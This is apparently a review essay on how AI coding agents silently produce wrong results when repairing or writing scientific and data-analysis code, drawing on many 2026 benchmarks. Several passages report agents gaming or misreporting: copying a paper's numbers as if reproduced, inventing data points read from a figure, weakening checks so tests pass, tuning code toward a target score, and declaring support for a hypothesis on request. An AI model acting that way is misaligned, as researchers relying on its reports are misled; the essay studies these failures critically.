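
| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with and without guidance | 21 | 12 |
| Solved only with guidance | 8 | 9 |
| Solved only without guidance | 12 | 3 |
| Solved neither way | 50 | 67 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 33 tasks without guidance and 29 with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 15 without guidance and 21 with it. So guidance seems to have hurt the stronger model and helped the weaker one. A sign test can check whether chance could explain this. It uses only the tasks where a model's result differed with and without guidance. If guidance made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to change from solved to unsolved or the reverse.

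DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 12 such tasks, which split 9 to 3. Twelve coin tosses can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. The number of ways to get three heads or fewer is

1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299

and there are another 299 ways to get nine or more. A split at least this uneven therefore happens by chance in 598 of 4,096 cases, or 14.6%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 tasks split 12 to 8, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 50% of the time.

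Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To reach that level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have needed a split of 10 to 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol one of 15 to 5. Guidance may still have an effect, because an experiment with so few differing results could easily miss a moderate one. GPT-5.6 Sol's leaderboard score also changed by seven tasks, more than the four-task difference between its results with and without guidance.

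Xu and colleagues suggest, from reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, that well-grounded guidance narrows the search for a repair, while poorly matched guidance makes an agent settle too early on the explanation it was given. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare good guidance with bad guidance. The blog post advises researchers to give an agent verified scientific facts or none at all, which is a firmer rule than these results can support.

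Guidance didn't reliably save effort either. GPT-5.6 Sol read about 4% less text per task with it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read 53% more.

### Patches that break a physical law

An earlier benchmark, *AInsteinBench* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Princeton University, includes detailed cases of scientifically wrong repairs. It has 244 tasks from six widely used scientific packages. Most involve bugs that the packages' maintainers had fixed, and some require the agent to rebuild a component that the researchers had removed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 44.0% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved 7.0%. Opus 4.5 solved 67.6% of the quantum computing tasks but only 19.6% of those in RDKit, a chemistry package where many tasks depend on the three-dimensional shape of molecules.

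The best models opened or edited the files that needed changing in more than 70% of tasks, so finding the right part of the program was often not the obstacle.

One task comes from PySCF, a quantum chemistry package. In the method concerned, electrons occupy orbitals, and each orbital holds up to two. To help the calculation settle, the program can spread electrons over several orbitals as fractions. It works with half the number of electrons and doubles the result at the end:

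2 × (sum of the fractions) = number of electrons

For a molecule with 15 electrons, the fractions must add up to half that number, 7.5. The program had been rounding this to 8, which gave the molecule 16 electrons. The agent's patch calculated the half as (15 + 1) / 2, which is also 8, so the molecule still had 16. The patched program runs and can finish its calculation normally. For 14 electrons, the patch rounds 7.5 down to 7 and gets the right total, so tests on molecules with an even number of electrons wouldn't reveal the fault. The correct repair lets the fractions for 15 electrons add up to 7.5.

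Half an item in a count is correct in this method, but it usually means a bug in ordinary programming, where an agent would be sensible to round it.

In another PySCF task, a calculation on diamond failed to converge because of a wrong sign in a formula that relates one part of the crystal to another. The error also made an energy positive when it had to be negative. That energy is a sum of fractions whose numerators are squares and whose denominators are the energies of occupied orbitals minus those of empty ones. In an insulator such as diamond, the occupied orbitals have lower energies, so every fraction is negative. The agent noticed the impossible energy but blamed the order of the orbitals and added code to sort them. The correct fix was to flip one sign in a different file.

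*AInsteinBench* also describes an agent's patch that passed all the tests but was scientifically wrong. RDKit can generate three-dimensional shapes for molecules, and it should refuse if a shape is geometrically impossible. It had been refusing some legitimate molecules with small fused rings. The maintainers loosened the rule for those rings only, but the agent loosened it for every molecule, cutting one threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 and another from 0.30 to 0.15. RDKit then accepted the legitimate molecules but also some impossible ones, which the tests did not cover.

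The benchmark also rejected a valid fix. A calculation on an oxygen atom wasn't converging, and an agent's repair made it reach the right energy to nine decimal places. The repaired calculation took about 16 iterations and the test allowed only 9, although the bug report didn't include a speed requirement. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, and they don't report how many of the 244 tasks have tests that are too loose or too strict.

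### More capable models and wrong numbers

If models get better at writing code that runs, a larger share of their remaining mistakes should be code that runs but gives a wrong result. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli et al., 2026) studies this for quantum solvers, programs that use quantum computing methods to solve problems in physics, chemistry and optimisation. The models wrote new programs rather than repairing a researcher's code, though each could revise its own program up to nine times.

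The team tested five language models on five families of problems. After each attempt, a conventional solver calculated the right answer, and the attempt succeeded if its result was close enough. The easiest families were a model of magnets and a problem about splitting a network in two. Averaged over the language models, about 88% and 91% of runs on these, respectively, succeeded within ten attempts. For the Fermi-Hubbard model, which describes electrons in a solid, the figure was 2.8%.

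Baresi and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their failures shift from broken code to wrong numbers. The contrast is sharpest between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models. The table shows how many of each model's attempts failed and how many of those ran but returned a wrong number. The wrong-number counts are calculated from the published percentages.

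| Problem family | DeepSeek-V3.2, failed | DeepSeek-V3.2, wrong number | GPT-5.2, failed | GPT-5.2, wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons in a solid (Fermi-Hubbard) | 800 | 0 | 762 | 1 |
| Magnets (Ising) | 231 | 32 | 45 | 17 |
| Splitting a network (MaxCut) | 359 | 76 | 42 | 22 |
| Particle physics (Schwinger) | 800 | 3 | 670 | 478 |
| Hydrogen molecule | 793 | 22 | 43 | 39 |

About three quarters of GPT-5.2's failed attempts in the first family ran out of time, while wrong numbers made up a much larger share of its failures in the last four. The comparison exaggerates how bad DeepSeek-V3.2 is at programming, because many of its failures came from mixing explanations into answers that were supposed to contain only code, which a person would delete before running the program. The trend is also less consistent across the other three models. For example, Qwen3-Coder-480B failed far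 more often than GPT-5.2 on the hydrogen molecule, and 87% of its failures there were wrong numbers.

For a researcher, the number of wrong results matters more than their share of the failures. On the magnets and the network problem, GPT-5.2 returned fewer wrong numbers than DeepSeek-V3.2 because it failed much less often. But on the particle physics problem, GPT-5.2, the better model at programming, returned about 478 wrong numbers, while DeepSeek-V3.2 returned 3. Many of the 478 came from revisions of the same program, so they aren't all independent mistakes.

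In half of the runs, the model also received the correct answer after each failure. This did not significantly change its chance of success, and Baresi and colleagues infer that developers may get correct programs without a reference answer. But every run used a reference answer, because the loop compared each result with the conventional solver's before deciding whether to continue. Without that comparison, the loop would presumably have stopped at the first program that ran, as the prompt-based loop for the R studies did.

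### When the published source leaves something out

An agent can also get the science wrong by following the literature too closely. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from TMAP8, an Idaho National Laboratory program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of fusion reactors. The team used agents to build two new validation cases, which compare a simulation with published measurements. An agent could make the same mistakes when restoring missing code from a paper, although neither case was a repair.

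In the first case, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 implemented a published model of tritium in a lithium ceramic. Neutrons damage the ceramic, and the damaged spots, called defects, trap tritium. When the material heats up, the defects heal and release it. In simplified form, the model is:

change in trapped tritium = tritium caught − tritium escaping − tritium freed by healing defects

The agent left out the last term. Bhave and colleagues describe the paper it worked from both as ambiguous on this point and as omitting the term. Without the term, the simulation kept too much tritium in the material and didn't respond properly to the healing of defects.

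As a precaution, the developer had required the agent to read the paper, explain which physical processes were probably at work and propose a plan before writing any code. The omission still got through, and the automated checks alone didn't expose it. People found it through critical review and extensive testing of the model. Bhave and colleagues argue that an agent working from a published description tends to copy the description's faults along with its correct parts. One case can't show how often that happens, and a human programmer who trusted the paper might have made the same mistake.

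A good fit to the data may hide a missing process, because parameters with enough freedom can partly make up for it. The team later adjusted the model's parameters to match the measurements, which cut the average error from 23.1% to 9.2%.

The second case had no published model to copy. Codex, running GPT-5.4, helped develop one for the release of deuterium, another form of hydrogen, from tungsten with a thin layer of oxide. The experimental values existed only as curves in a figure, so the team asked the agent to read them off. It captured some of the complicated trends but ignored some points and made up others, without indicating any doubt. The team eventually read the values off by hand. Using the agent's values would have meant judging the simulation partly against made-up data.

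## Missed analytical logic in data analysis scripts

A script that measures whether a reading programme improved test scores depends on many choices, such as which pupils to include, which column holds the score, how to combine the tables and which statistical model to fit. These choices make up its analytical logic. Changing one usually changes the result without causing an error message, and the new result tends to look as reasonable as the old one.

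### How a fix for a crash can change the analysis

A mistake as small as one digit can make an analysis wrong without stopping the script. An R script in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a test of how well models edit code from review comments, has three lines that run but are wrong. One counts observations above 0 instead of above 1, another reports group medians instead of means, and the third leaves a variable out of a regression. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, lists similar mistakes, such as joining the right tables on the wrong column or setting a filter's boundary incorrectly.

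Someone who repairs a crash can make the same kinds of mistake without meaning to touch the analysis. The table gives four invented examples.

| Crash | Change that clears it | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| County codes are text in one table and numbers in the other, so the tables won't join | Turn the numbers into text | Some counties no longer match and drop out |
| R can't fit a model to the logarithm of income because some incomes are 0 | Keep only incomes above 0 | People without an income leave the sample |
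| The column "income" doesn't exist | Use "income_gross" | The results describe income before tax, not after |
| The package for clustered standard errors is missing | Use R's default standard errors | The result looks more certain than it is |

In the first example, the right and wrong repairs are almost the same. US county codes have five digits, and the first two identify the state, so Los Angeles County in California is 06037. A file that stores the codes as numbers loses the leading zero and holds 6037. Converting the other table's text codes to numbers makes the join work, but converting the numbers to text produces "6037", which doesn't match "06037". By default, pandas keeps only the rows that match in both tables, so the script drops every county in the seven states whose codes start with zero, including California, and still prints a national average.

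Changing the standard errors is harder to notice because the estimated effect stays exactly the same. Suppose that whole schools, not individual pupils, took part in the reading programme. Pupils in the same school tend to resemble each other, so 30 pupils from one school carry less information than 30 from different schools, and the default formula ignores this. If each school has m pupils and the correlation between pupils in the same school is ρ, the right standard error is roughly

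default standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.1, the right standard error is about twice the default one (a factor of √3.9). If the programme raised scores by 2 points and the default standard error is 0.6, the effect is 3.3 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. With the right standard error of about 1.2, it is 1.7 standard errors from zero and not significant. A researcher who compares only the estimate with an earlier run would find no difference.

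### An audit of 580 failed analyses

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often DS-STAR, an agent that answers questions from collections of data files, fails silently. The agent repeatedly checks its plan against the results of its code. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks that cover science, law, finance and general data analysis. In 405 of those 580 tasks (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

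The 405 silent errors amount to 38% of all tasks. The real number may be higher, since the audit covered only runs that scored zero and some tasks give partial credit.

Yan and colleagues put each silent error into one of five categories. The examples here are illustrations.

- **Wrong scope or selection:** the agent uses the wrong files, rows or period, such as all patients when the question is about those over 65.
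- **Wrong transformation:** the agent combines or reshapes the data incorrectly, such as joining two tables so that rows repeat.
- **Wrong calculation:** the agent has the right data but applies the wrong formula, such as dividing by the wrong total.
- **Wrong output:** the agent delivers the answer in the wrong form, such as a fraction instead of a percentage.
- **Fabricated or unsupported data:** the agent fills a gap with values that don't come from the files.

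One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The correct table has five rows, with first place next to first place and so on. The agent combined the lists without a rule for pairing the rows, so each entry in one list appeared next to all five in the other. The table was well formed, but only five of its 25 rows were correct. In another task, an agent lost a whole year of data in a join that ran normally.

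Joins can inflate a table far more than this. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task that uses three files of hourly space weather measurements without header rows. The standard pandas command reads the first row of data as column names, and the join that follows runs without an error but produces a table 260 times too long. A simple check on how much the table had grown caught the problem.

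### How RADAR checks each step

Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch such errors while the agent is working. The agent submits its work as a series of operations of eight types, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query in the database language SQL. For queries and code, it also has to name the input tables. RADAR records what each operation finds, such as the number of rows and the values in a column, and compares later operations with that record. Several of its checks apply to the errors above:

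- **Joins:** if a query combines two tables of several rows each without a rule for pairing the rows, RADAR rejects it. The agent must supply a rule or confirm that it wants every combination. This check stops the 25-row table.
- **Filter values:** if a query selects the country "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns those two values. It does so only when its list is complete, meaning that the number of values on the list equals the number of distinct values in the column. A preview of the first few rows isn't enough.
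- **Empty results:** if a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR examines the values involved and reports back. The agent then decides what to do, because an empty result can be right.
- **Repairs:** if an SQL query crashes, a model may rewrite it, but RADAR rejects the new version if it reads from different data sources. A repair therefore can't switch to another table, though it could still change a filter.

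The table compares the two systems, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same 1,054 tasks. The percentages in the last three rows are shares of the tasks where that system delivered a result.

| Result | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered nothing | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors, share of deliveries | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

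Both parts of the system contribute. With the checks switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors. When it kept the checks but started with only basic information about the files, it made 409, about as many as DS-STAR.

### Why a wrong sample passes the checks

The percentages for wrong scope correspond to about 171 errors with DS-STAR and 161 with RADAR. All other silent errors together fell from about 234 to 128, so wrong scope makes up more than half of the silent errors that remain with RADAR.

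RADAR catches operations that conflict with the data, but a wrong sample usually doesn't conflict with the data. Suppose the question is about people of working age and the script keeps everyone aged 18 or over. The age column exists, the filter returns rows and the join works. Only the question shows that pensioners don't belong in the sample. A language model can compare the sample with the question, but DS-STAR already uses a model to check its work, and that model missed these errors.

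Sometimes even the question doesn't fully specify the analysis. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) looks for faults in the answer keys of benchmarks for agents. One task asks for the correlation between the length of protein-coding genes and their average activity, but the program that produced the official answer also filters the genes by activity, which the task doesn't mention. Another compares patients who have a disease with controls, and the official program adjusts for sex, though the task doesn't ask for it. An agent that follows either task's instructions exactly may get a different number, which would be marked wrong. Checking the sample automatically requires a full written account of the analysis, which few research notebooks contain.

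Written information about the dataset helps. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 90 programs without a description of the dataset, and 39 of them selected the wrong slice of data. When the model also received a short card listing the dataset's codes and units, only 4 of 90 programs made this error.

### Errors in different fields

The benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) shows how errors in scientific analysis differ between fields. Fifteen models answered questions about datasets from biology, chemistry, environmental science, geography and physics, and gave their reasoning. Most of the datasets are synthetic, so the team could compute the right answers from the equations that generated the data. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 58.3% of the open-ended questions correctly.

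The team read the wrong responses and labelled the first mistake in each. There are five labels, in the order in which an analysis proceeds:

- **Scope:** the model misunderstands what the question is about.
- **Variable:** it picks the wrong columns.
- **Function:** it chooses an unsuitable method or applies a method wrongly.
- **Relationship:** it misjudges how the variables affect each other.
- **Conclusion:** it draws an inference that its own analysis doesn't support.

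Each label's rate is the share of questions on which the mistake occurred, among those where it was possible. The table gives the rate that stood out in each field. For geography and physics, that rate is the highest of any field for its label, but it may not be the field's most common error.

| Field | Average accuracy | Error that stood out | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 39.2% | Function | 29.8% |
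| Chemistry | 41.9% | Relationship | 24.6% |
| Environmental science | 46.9% | Relationship | 27.0% |
| Geography | 39.9% | Scope | 9.9% |
| Physics | 41.4% | Variable | 14.5% |

In biology, the models usually found the relevant quantities but applied a general-purpose statistical procedure where the field uses a specialised one. In physics, they recalled the right equation but matched its symbols to the wrong columns or units.

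Shi and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer scope and variable errors, while function and relationship errors persisted. This seems to contradict Yan and colleagues, who found that scope was the most persistent problem. The results probably differ because many of Shi and colleagues' questions name the variables to use, whereas DS-STAR had to find the right files and rows itself. A researcher's script is closer to the second situation.

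Agents also have trouble choosing a suitable method in R. *DARE* (2026) tests a tool that helps agents find the right R function for a statistical task. Even with the tool, 378 of 1,000 runs were wrong. Of these, 209 produced a wrong value and 113 a wrong count, shape or selection.

### Safety scripts that ran and broke the rule

It is easier to tell whether a script is wrong when a rule determines the right answer. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) gave three models the same 150 requests for Python construction safety tools, such as a scaffold load calculator. The requests imitated those of safety managers, foremen and workers. Uddin ran the resulting 450 scripts and compared their logic with US workplace safety rules.

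| Model | Scripts that ran, of 150 | Ran but broke the rule | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 80 | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 | 41.4% |
| All three | 384 | 174 | 45.3% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the most scripts that ran and also had the highest share of silent errors among them.

One script checks whether scaffold planks can hold two workers of 180 pounds each. It compares their combined weight of 360 pounds with a plank strength of 500 pounds and reports that the planks are safe. The rule requires a plank to hold four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds in this case.

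Another script gives the right answer for the wrong reason. It checks whether a guardrail will hold a worker who leans on it, using an invented strength of 500 newtons and an invented worker who weighs 687 newtons. It correctly reports that the rail is too weak, but it never checks the 890 newtons that the rule requires. It would therefore approve the same rail for a worker weighing 490 newtons (about 50 kg). A test that used only the heavier worker would not catch the error.

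The rates are rough. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the scripts without being given the text of the rules. Two software developers checked 90 of its verdicts and mostly agreed, but neither was a safety specialist. Uddin also told the models to make up test values for any missing information, so they invented some of the numbers because the prompt asked them to. All three tested models are small and now old.

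### What happens when models repair an analysis

Yan, Shi and Uddin all had models produce new analyses rather than repair a researcher's broken script, so their rates don't show how often a repair goes wrong. Tests of repair are rarer, and neither Shah and colleagues' R benchmark nor DSDBench gives a rate of silent errors.

In one condition of the test with Eurostat data, programs that failed went back to Claude Sonnet 5 with the error message for up to two repairs. This happened in 20 of 90 runs. All 20 programs eventually ran, but only 14 gave the right answer. In the other six, repair turned a visible failure into a silent error.

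In another condition, the model received the original request again, with no mention of the failure. Ten of the 15 programs it redid were correct, nearly the same rate as with the error messages. Both conditions ended with 69 correct answers out of 90. A few more programs ran with the error messages, but no more answers were correct, presumably because a crash message contains no information about which data to select.

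Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025), in *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, found that how much a repair loop helps depends on the data. They used Devstral-24B, an openly available model, and returned error messages to it for up to six rounds. Scripts for NASA satellite data kept improving, since many of the crashes came from wrong paths inside the data files. Scripts for MRI scans improved little or not at all, because their faults were in how they processed the images. Like the prompt-based loop for the R studies, this one stopped as soon as a script ran.

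The evidence is more encouraging for SQL queries when the user knows that something is wrong. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people complicated queries that were valid SQL but didn't do what the task required. Participants finished 32 of 43 tasks with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and 5 of 16 with only a search engine. The comparison is rough because finishing didn't guarantee a correct query and each person did only one task without a model. Sullivan and colleagues also tried the models alone and judged them already capable SQL debuggers.

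This is a big change from 2025, when *SWE-SQL* (2025) introduced BIRD-CRITIC, a benchmark of real users' faulty queries. The best model tested then, o3-mini, solved 38.9% of the 530 problems in one widely used version of SQL, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). However, the two sets of queries differ, and Sullivan and colleagues' participants had a written statement of what each query should do.

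### Notebooks that got their scores back

The largest direct test of repair concerns machine learning notebooks. In *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) collected 12,106 Python notebooks from Kaggle, a site that runs prediction contests. Each notebook had a recorded score for its predictions, but only 26% still reached that score with current software. The study counted a notebook as reaching its score if repeated runs showed no statistically detectable difference or, for notebooks that give the same score every time, if the difference was at most 10%.

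The team then built a loop to repair 8,210 of the remaining notebooks. It runs each notebook and asks a model to speed it up if it takes too long, fix it if it has errors, or adjust the code to bring the score closer if it runs but misses its score. The loop allows up to 16 changes.

One notebook was written to predict which of seven forest types covers a piece of land. The data number the types from 1 to 7, but a newer version of the prediction library requires numbers that start at 0, so the notebook crashed. The model's repair renumbered the types from 0 to 6, and the notebook ran. Such a repair must also add 1 to the predictions at the end, or every piece of land gets the number of the wrong type. The repaired notebook scored 0.938, compared with 0.875 originally, which was close enough to count as a success.

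With GPT-5.2, 40.1% of the notebooks reached their score again. With GPT-OSS-120b, a weaker model that OpenAI has made openly available, 44.9% did.

Two people compared 368 notebooks before and after repair to check whether they still did the same thing. They judged 71.5% of GPT-5.2's versions and 52.7% of GPT-OSS-120b's to be equivalent to the original. The sample's size suggests that the team drew it from all the notebooks, not only the restored ones, so the rates among restored notebooks may be different.

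The weaker model therefore restored more scores while changing more of the analyses. Nearly half of the changed notebooks (47.6% with GPT-5.2) changed because the model adjusted the code to reach the score. About 15% of all GPT-5.2's notebooks and 25% of all GPT-OSS-120b's changed for other reasons.

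## Fixes shaped by the published result

A researcher repairing someone else's script often has the accompanying paper and can give both to the model. The methods section describes what the code should do, and in Shah and colleagues' R experiment, extra context helped most when part of the calculation was missing. But the paper also contains the number the code should produce, so a model can try changes until that number appears, whether or not they restore the method.

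### How a matching number can mislead

Take the five survey incomes again: 20, 30, 40, 110 and a refusal. The authors replaced the refusal with the median of the other four and published an average of 47. Suppose they later found that the fourth income was really 98, and corrected the data file but not the paper. A model that repairs the script now gets these averages:

| Repair | Average with the corrected data |
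|---|---|
| Drop the refusal | 188 / 4 = 47 |
| Count the refusal as 0 | 188 / 5 = 37.6 |
| Fill in the median, 35 | 223 / 5 = 44.6 |

Dropping the refusal is the wrong repair, even though it reproduces the published number exactly. The correct repair gives 44.6, which looks like a failure but is the only result that would lead anyone to discover that the paper and the data no longer agree.

Matching a published result is better evidence of a correct method when there are many numbers to match. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for the welfare state. With the original code, the agents reproduced practically all of them, which a wrong method would be very unlikely to do by chance. One cell differed from the published table because the 2014 study printed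 two significance stars where its own legend allowed one. An agent that adjusted its output to agree with the 2014 study would have copied the misprint.

The agents also tried the same task without the code. For each coefficient, they had to match the odds ratio, the z-score and the significance stars. Codex got all three exactly right for 1.1% of the coefficients when it had only the methods, and for 39.4% when it also had the published results. Claude Code stayed below 1% either way. Codex's share of correct odds ratios hardly changed (58.1% without the results, 56.9% with them), so the gain must have come mostly from the z-scores, which also depend on the standard error. Alizadeh and colleagues think that in some runs the agent worked out which Stata routine and rounding rule the original analysis used.

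Trying routines until dozens of z-scores agree is a sensible way to recover a lost detail, but it is much riskier when only one number has to match, as with the incomes.

### Agents on real replication packages

SocSci-Repro-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests agents on the code and data behind 54 published papers in political science, psychology, sociology and communication. Codex had its troubles with Stata and RStudio on this benchmark. The benchmark's developers ran each paper's package by hand three times and kept only the results that matched the paper every time. From these they wrote 211 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient to three decimals or saying which measure in a figure has the highest value. Another ten tasks require results that can't be reproduced because the package lacks the necessary data.

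The developers removed titles, authors and result files from the packages so that the agents couldn't easily recognise the papers. The agents had no web access. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex each ran everything three times.

Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code answered every task correctly for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Most of the faults were execution errors common in shared code, and Claude Code handled them without being told how. These were real faults in real packages, so the result is good evidence that a current agent can repair paths, packages and software environments.

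Codex got 47.2% of the tasks right with the instructions that Claude Code received, and 62.1% after the developers added advice on resolving such problems. It still failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Some of the gap between the agents may therefore come from the instructions or the setup.

The 93.4% repair rate covers only packages that had already produced the right results for a person, not research code in general. Their analytical logic was intact and only the surroundings needed fixing, so the benchmark is closest to category A in the R experiment, the easiest one for the agents.

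### Copying a number when the data are missing

One of the 54 papers estimates how many people cheat on online surveys, using a German and an American sample. The package contains only the German data, from which an agent can calculate that 23.6% of the respondents cheated at least once. In the benchmark, the agent must also report the American proportion, or answer "No Data" if the data needed to reproduce it are missing.

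Given only the code and the data, both agents correctly refused every time. The developers then reran the tasks with the paper added. In a third version, the agents had the paper and a new prompt written as if by the project's lead researcher. In it, the researcher said the team wanted to report uncertainty as transparently as possible, then asked the agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and choose the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper".

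The table shows how often the agents correctly refused, out of 30 answers (ten tasks, three runs), and their accuracy on all 221 tasks.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, correct refusals | Codex, correct refusals | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Code, data and paper | 19 (63.3%) | 27 (90%) | 94.5% | 65.4% |
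| Code, data, paper and the request for the closest results | 21 (70%) | 18 (60%) | 94.1% | 74.1% |

When the agents should have refused but didn't, they took numbers from the paper. For the American sample, that would mean reporting the published proportion as though the code had produced it. Anyone checking the number against the paper would find an exact match and conclude that the result had been reproduced.

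Among runs that had the paper, switching from the ordinary prompt to the new one lowered Codex's correct refusals from 90% to 60%, while Claude Code's rose slightly, from 63.3% to 70%. The developers report that the new prompt also lowered Claude Code's rate, from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the paper. For Claude Code, having the paper was enough to lower correct refusals, and the request for agreement added nothing measurable.

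The sample is only ten tasks, and three runs of the same task are not independent tests. Codex's three wrong answers with the paper could all come from one task that it failed in every run. Claude Code's 11 wrong answers must involve at least four tasks, so its fall is unlikely to be due to one odd task. Its change from 19 to 21 refusals is too small to be meaningful.

Missing data are much more common in practice than in this benchmark, where they account for fewer than 5% of the tasks. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) classifies 420 claims, drawn from 20 papers, that a reproduction attempt failed to recover. The data were unavailable for 212 of them. Kashiwa and colleagues found that missing data also caused most of their failures to rescue notebooks. A model should therefore refuse in many of the cases where a researcher would most like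 help.

### Copying that a benchmark can't detect

Claude Code's overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5% when it had the paper, even though it got 11 more answers wrong on the missing-data tasks. Its accuracy on the other 211 tasks must therefore have risen from about 93% to 96%.

Part of that gain may also come from copying. The developers had kept only results that matched the paper, so the published answer is the correct one for all of those 211 tasks. An agent that couldn't get a script to run could copy the number from the paper and get full marks. Copying loses points only on the ten tasks where the correct answer is "No Data".

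The same doubt applies to Codex's improvement when it was asked for the closest results. The share of tasks for which it produced no answer fell from 17.8% to 0.5%. The developers think having a goal made the agent work through errors it would otherwise have given up on. That is possible, and Codex's accuracy did rise by almost nine points compared with when it had the ordinary prompt and the paper. But an agent that copies a number also always has an answer, and the scores can't be used to distinguish persistence from copying.

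An agent that recognises the study may not even need the paper. The developers also tested Claude Code and Codex on 28 social science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, which leaves titles and authors visible. Both agents got every task right. When the developers hid the titles and authors, Claude Code got 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The developers conclude that the agents had retrieved or guessed some answers from what they knew about the papers.

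Most of Codex's drop came from runs that gave no answer, which rose from none to 16.7%. Hiding an author's name shouldn't stop code from running, so either Codex had been answering some questions without a working script, or the editing made some packages harder to run. In both cases, the perfect scores with visible names are weak evidence of how an agent would do on a script from an unpublished project.

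Models don't always copy the published result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and one central claim from each of 180 published studies and had it write new code to test the claim. They told it to calculate its statistics by running code and not to reuse the reported ones. Its effect size came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 24% of the studies when it had the full paper and in 22% when it had only the abstract. If the model had been copying on any scale, the full paper should have produced far more matches.

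The model's estimates still leaned towards the published results. Across 82 of the studies, which other researchers had already reanalysed, its effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with those of the human reanalysts (0.11). This may not reflect bias, because the model had to test the paper's claim using the paper, while the reanalysts could choose their own methods. Even so, an agent that has the paper is a poor substitute for an independent second analyst. Another option is to withhold the results altogether, as in studies such as *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), where agents rebuild an analysis from its description.

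### A stated belief and an instruction to find support

The request for the closest results presented a search for the published number as a way to measure uncertainty. It didn't call for anything dishonest, and that wording seems to matter. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), Asher and colleagues had two coding agents analyse four published datasets that show little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the request was phrased as reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically through different versions of the analysis.

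Alizadeh and colleagues separated two kinds of pressure that a researcher might put on an agent: stating a belief and asking for a particular finding. They used data from a many-analyst study in which 73 research teams had independently used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each carried out 20 new analyses, from a written plan to a verdict, rather than repairing existing ones.

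One version of the prompt began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. Another told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis, in nearly the same words as the SocSci-Repro-Bench prompt. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent concluded that the data support the hypothesis.

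| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief did not move the estimates. The average effect Claude Code and Codex found was −0.008 standard deviations with the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief, a slight change in the opposite direction to the belief. Among the human teams, those opposed to immigration had reported an average of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The belief did change the agents' methods. Claude Code included more countries and Codex added controls for differences between countries and years, but these changes didn't push the results either way. Supportive verdicts increased slightly, but by no more than chance would produce in 20 runs.

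The instruction to select supporting results changed Claude Code's conclusions almost completely but hardly changed its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with wide overlap between the two sets of runs. Most estimates still didn't support the hypothesis, but Claude Code concluded in 18 of its 20 reports that the data did, a problem that comparing only the coefficients would have missed.

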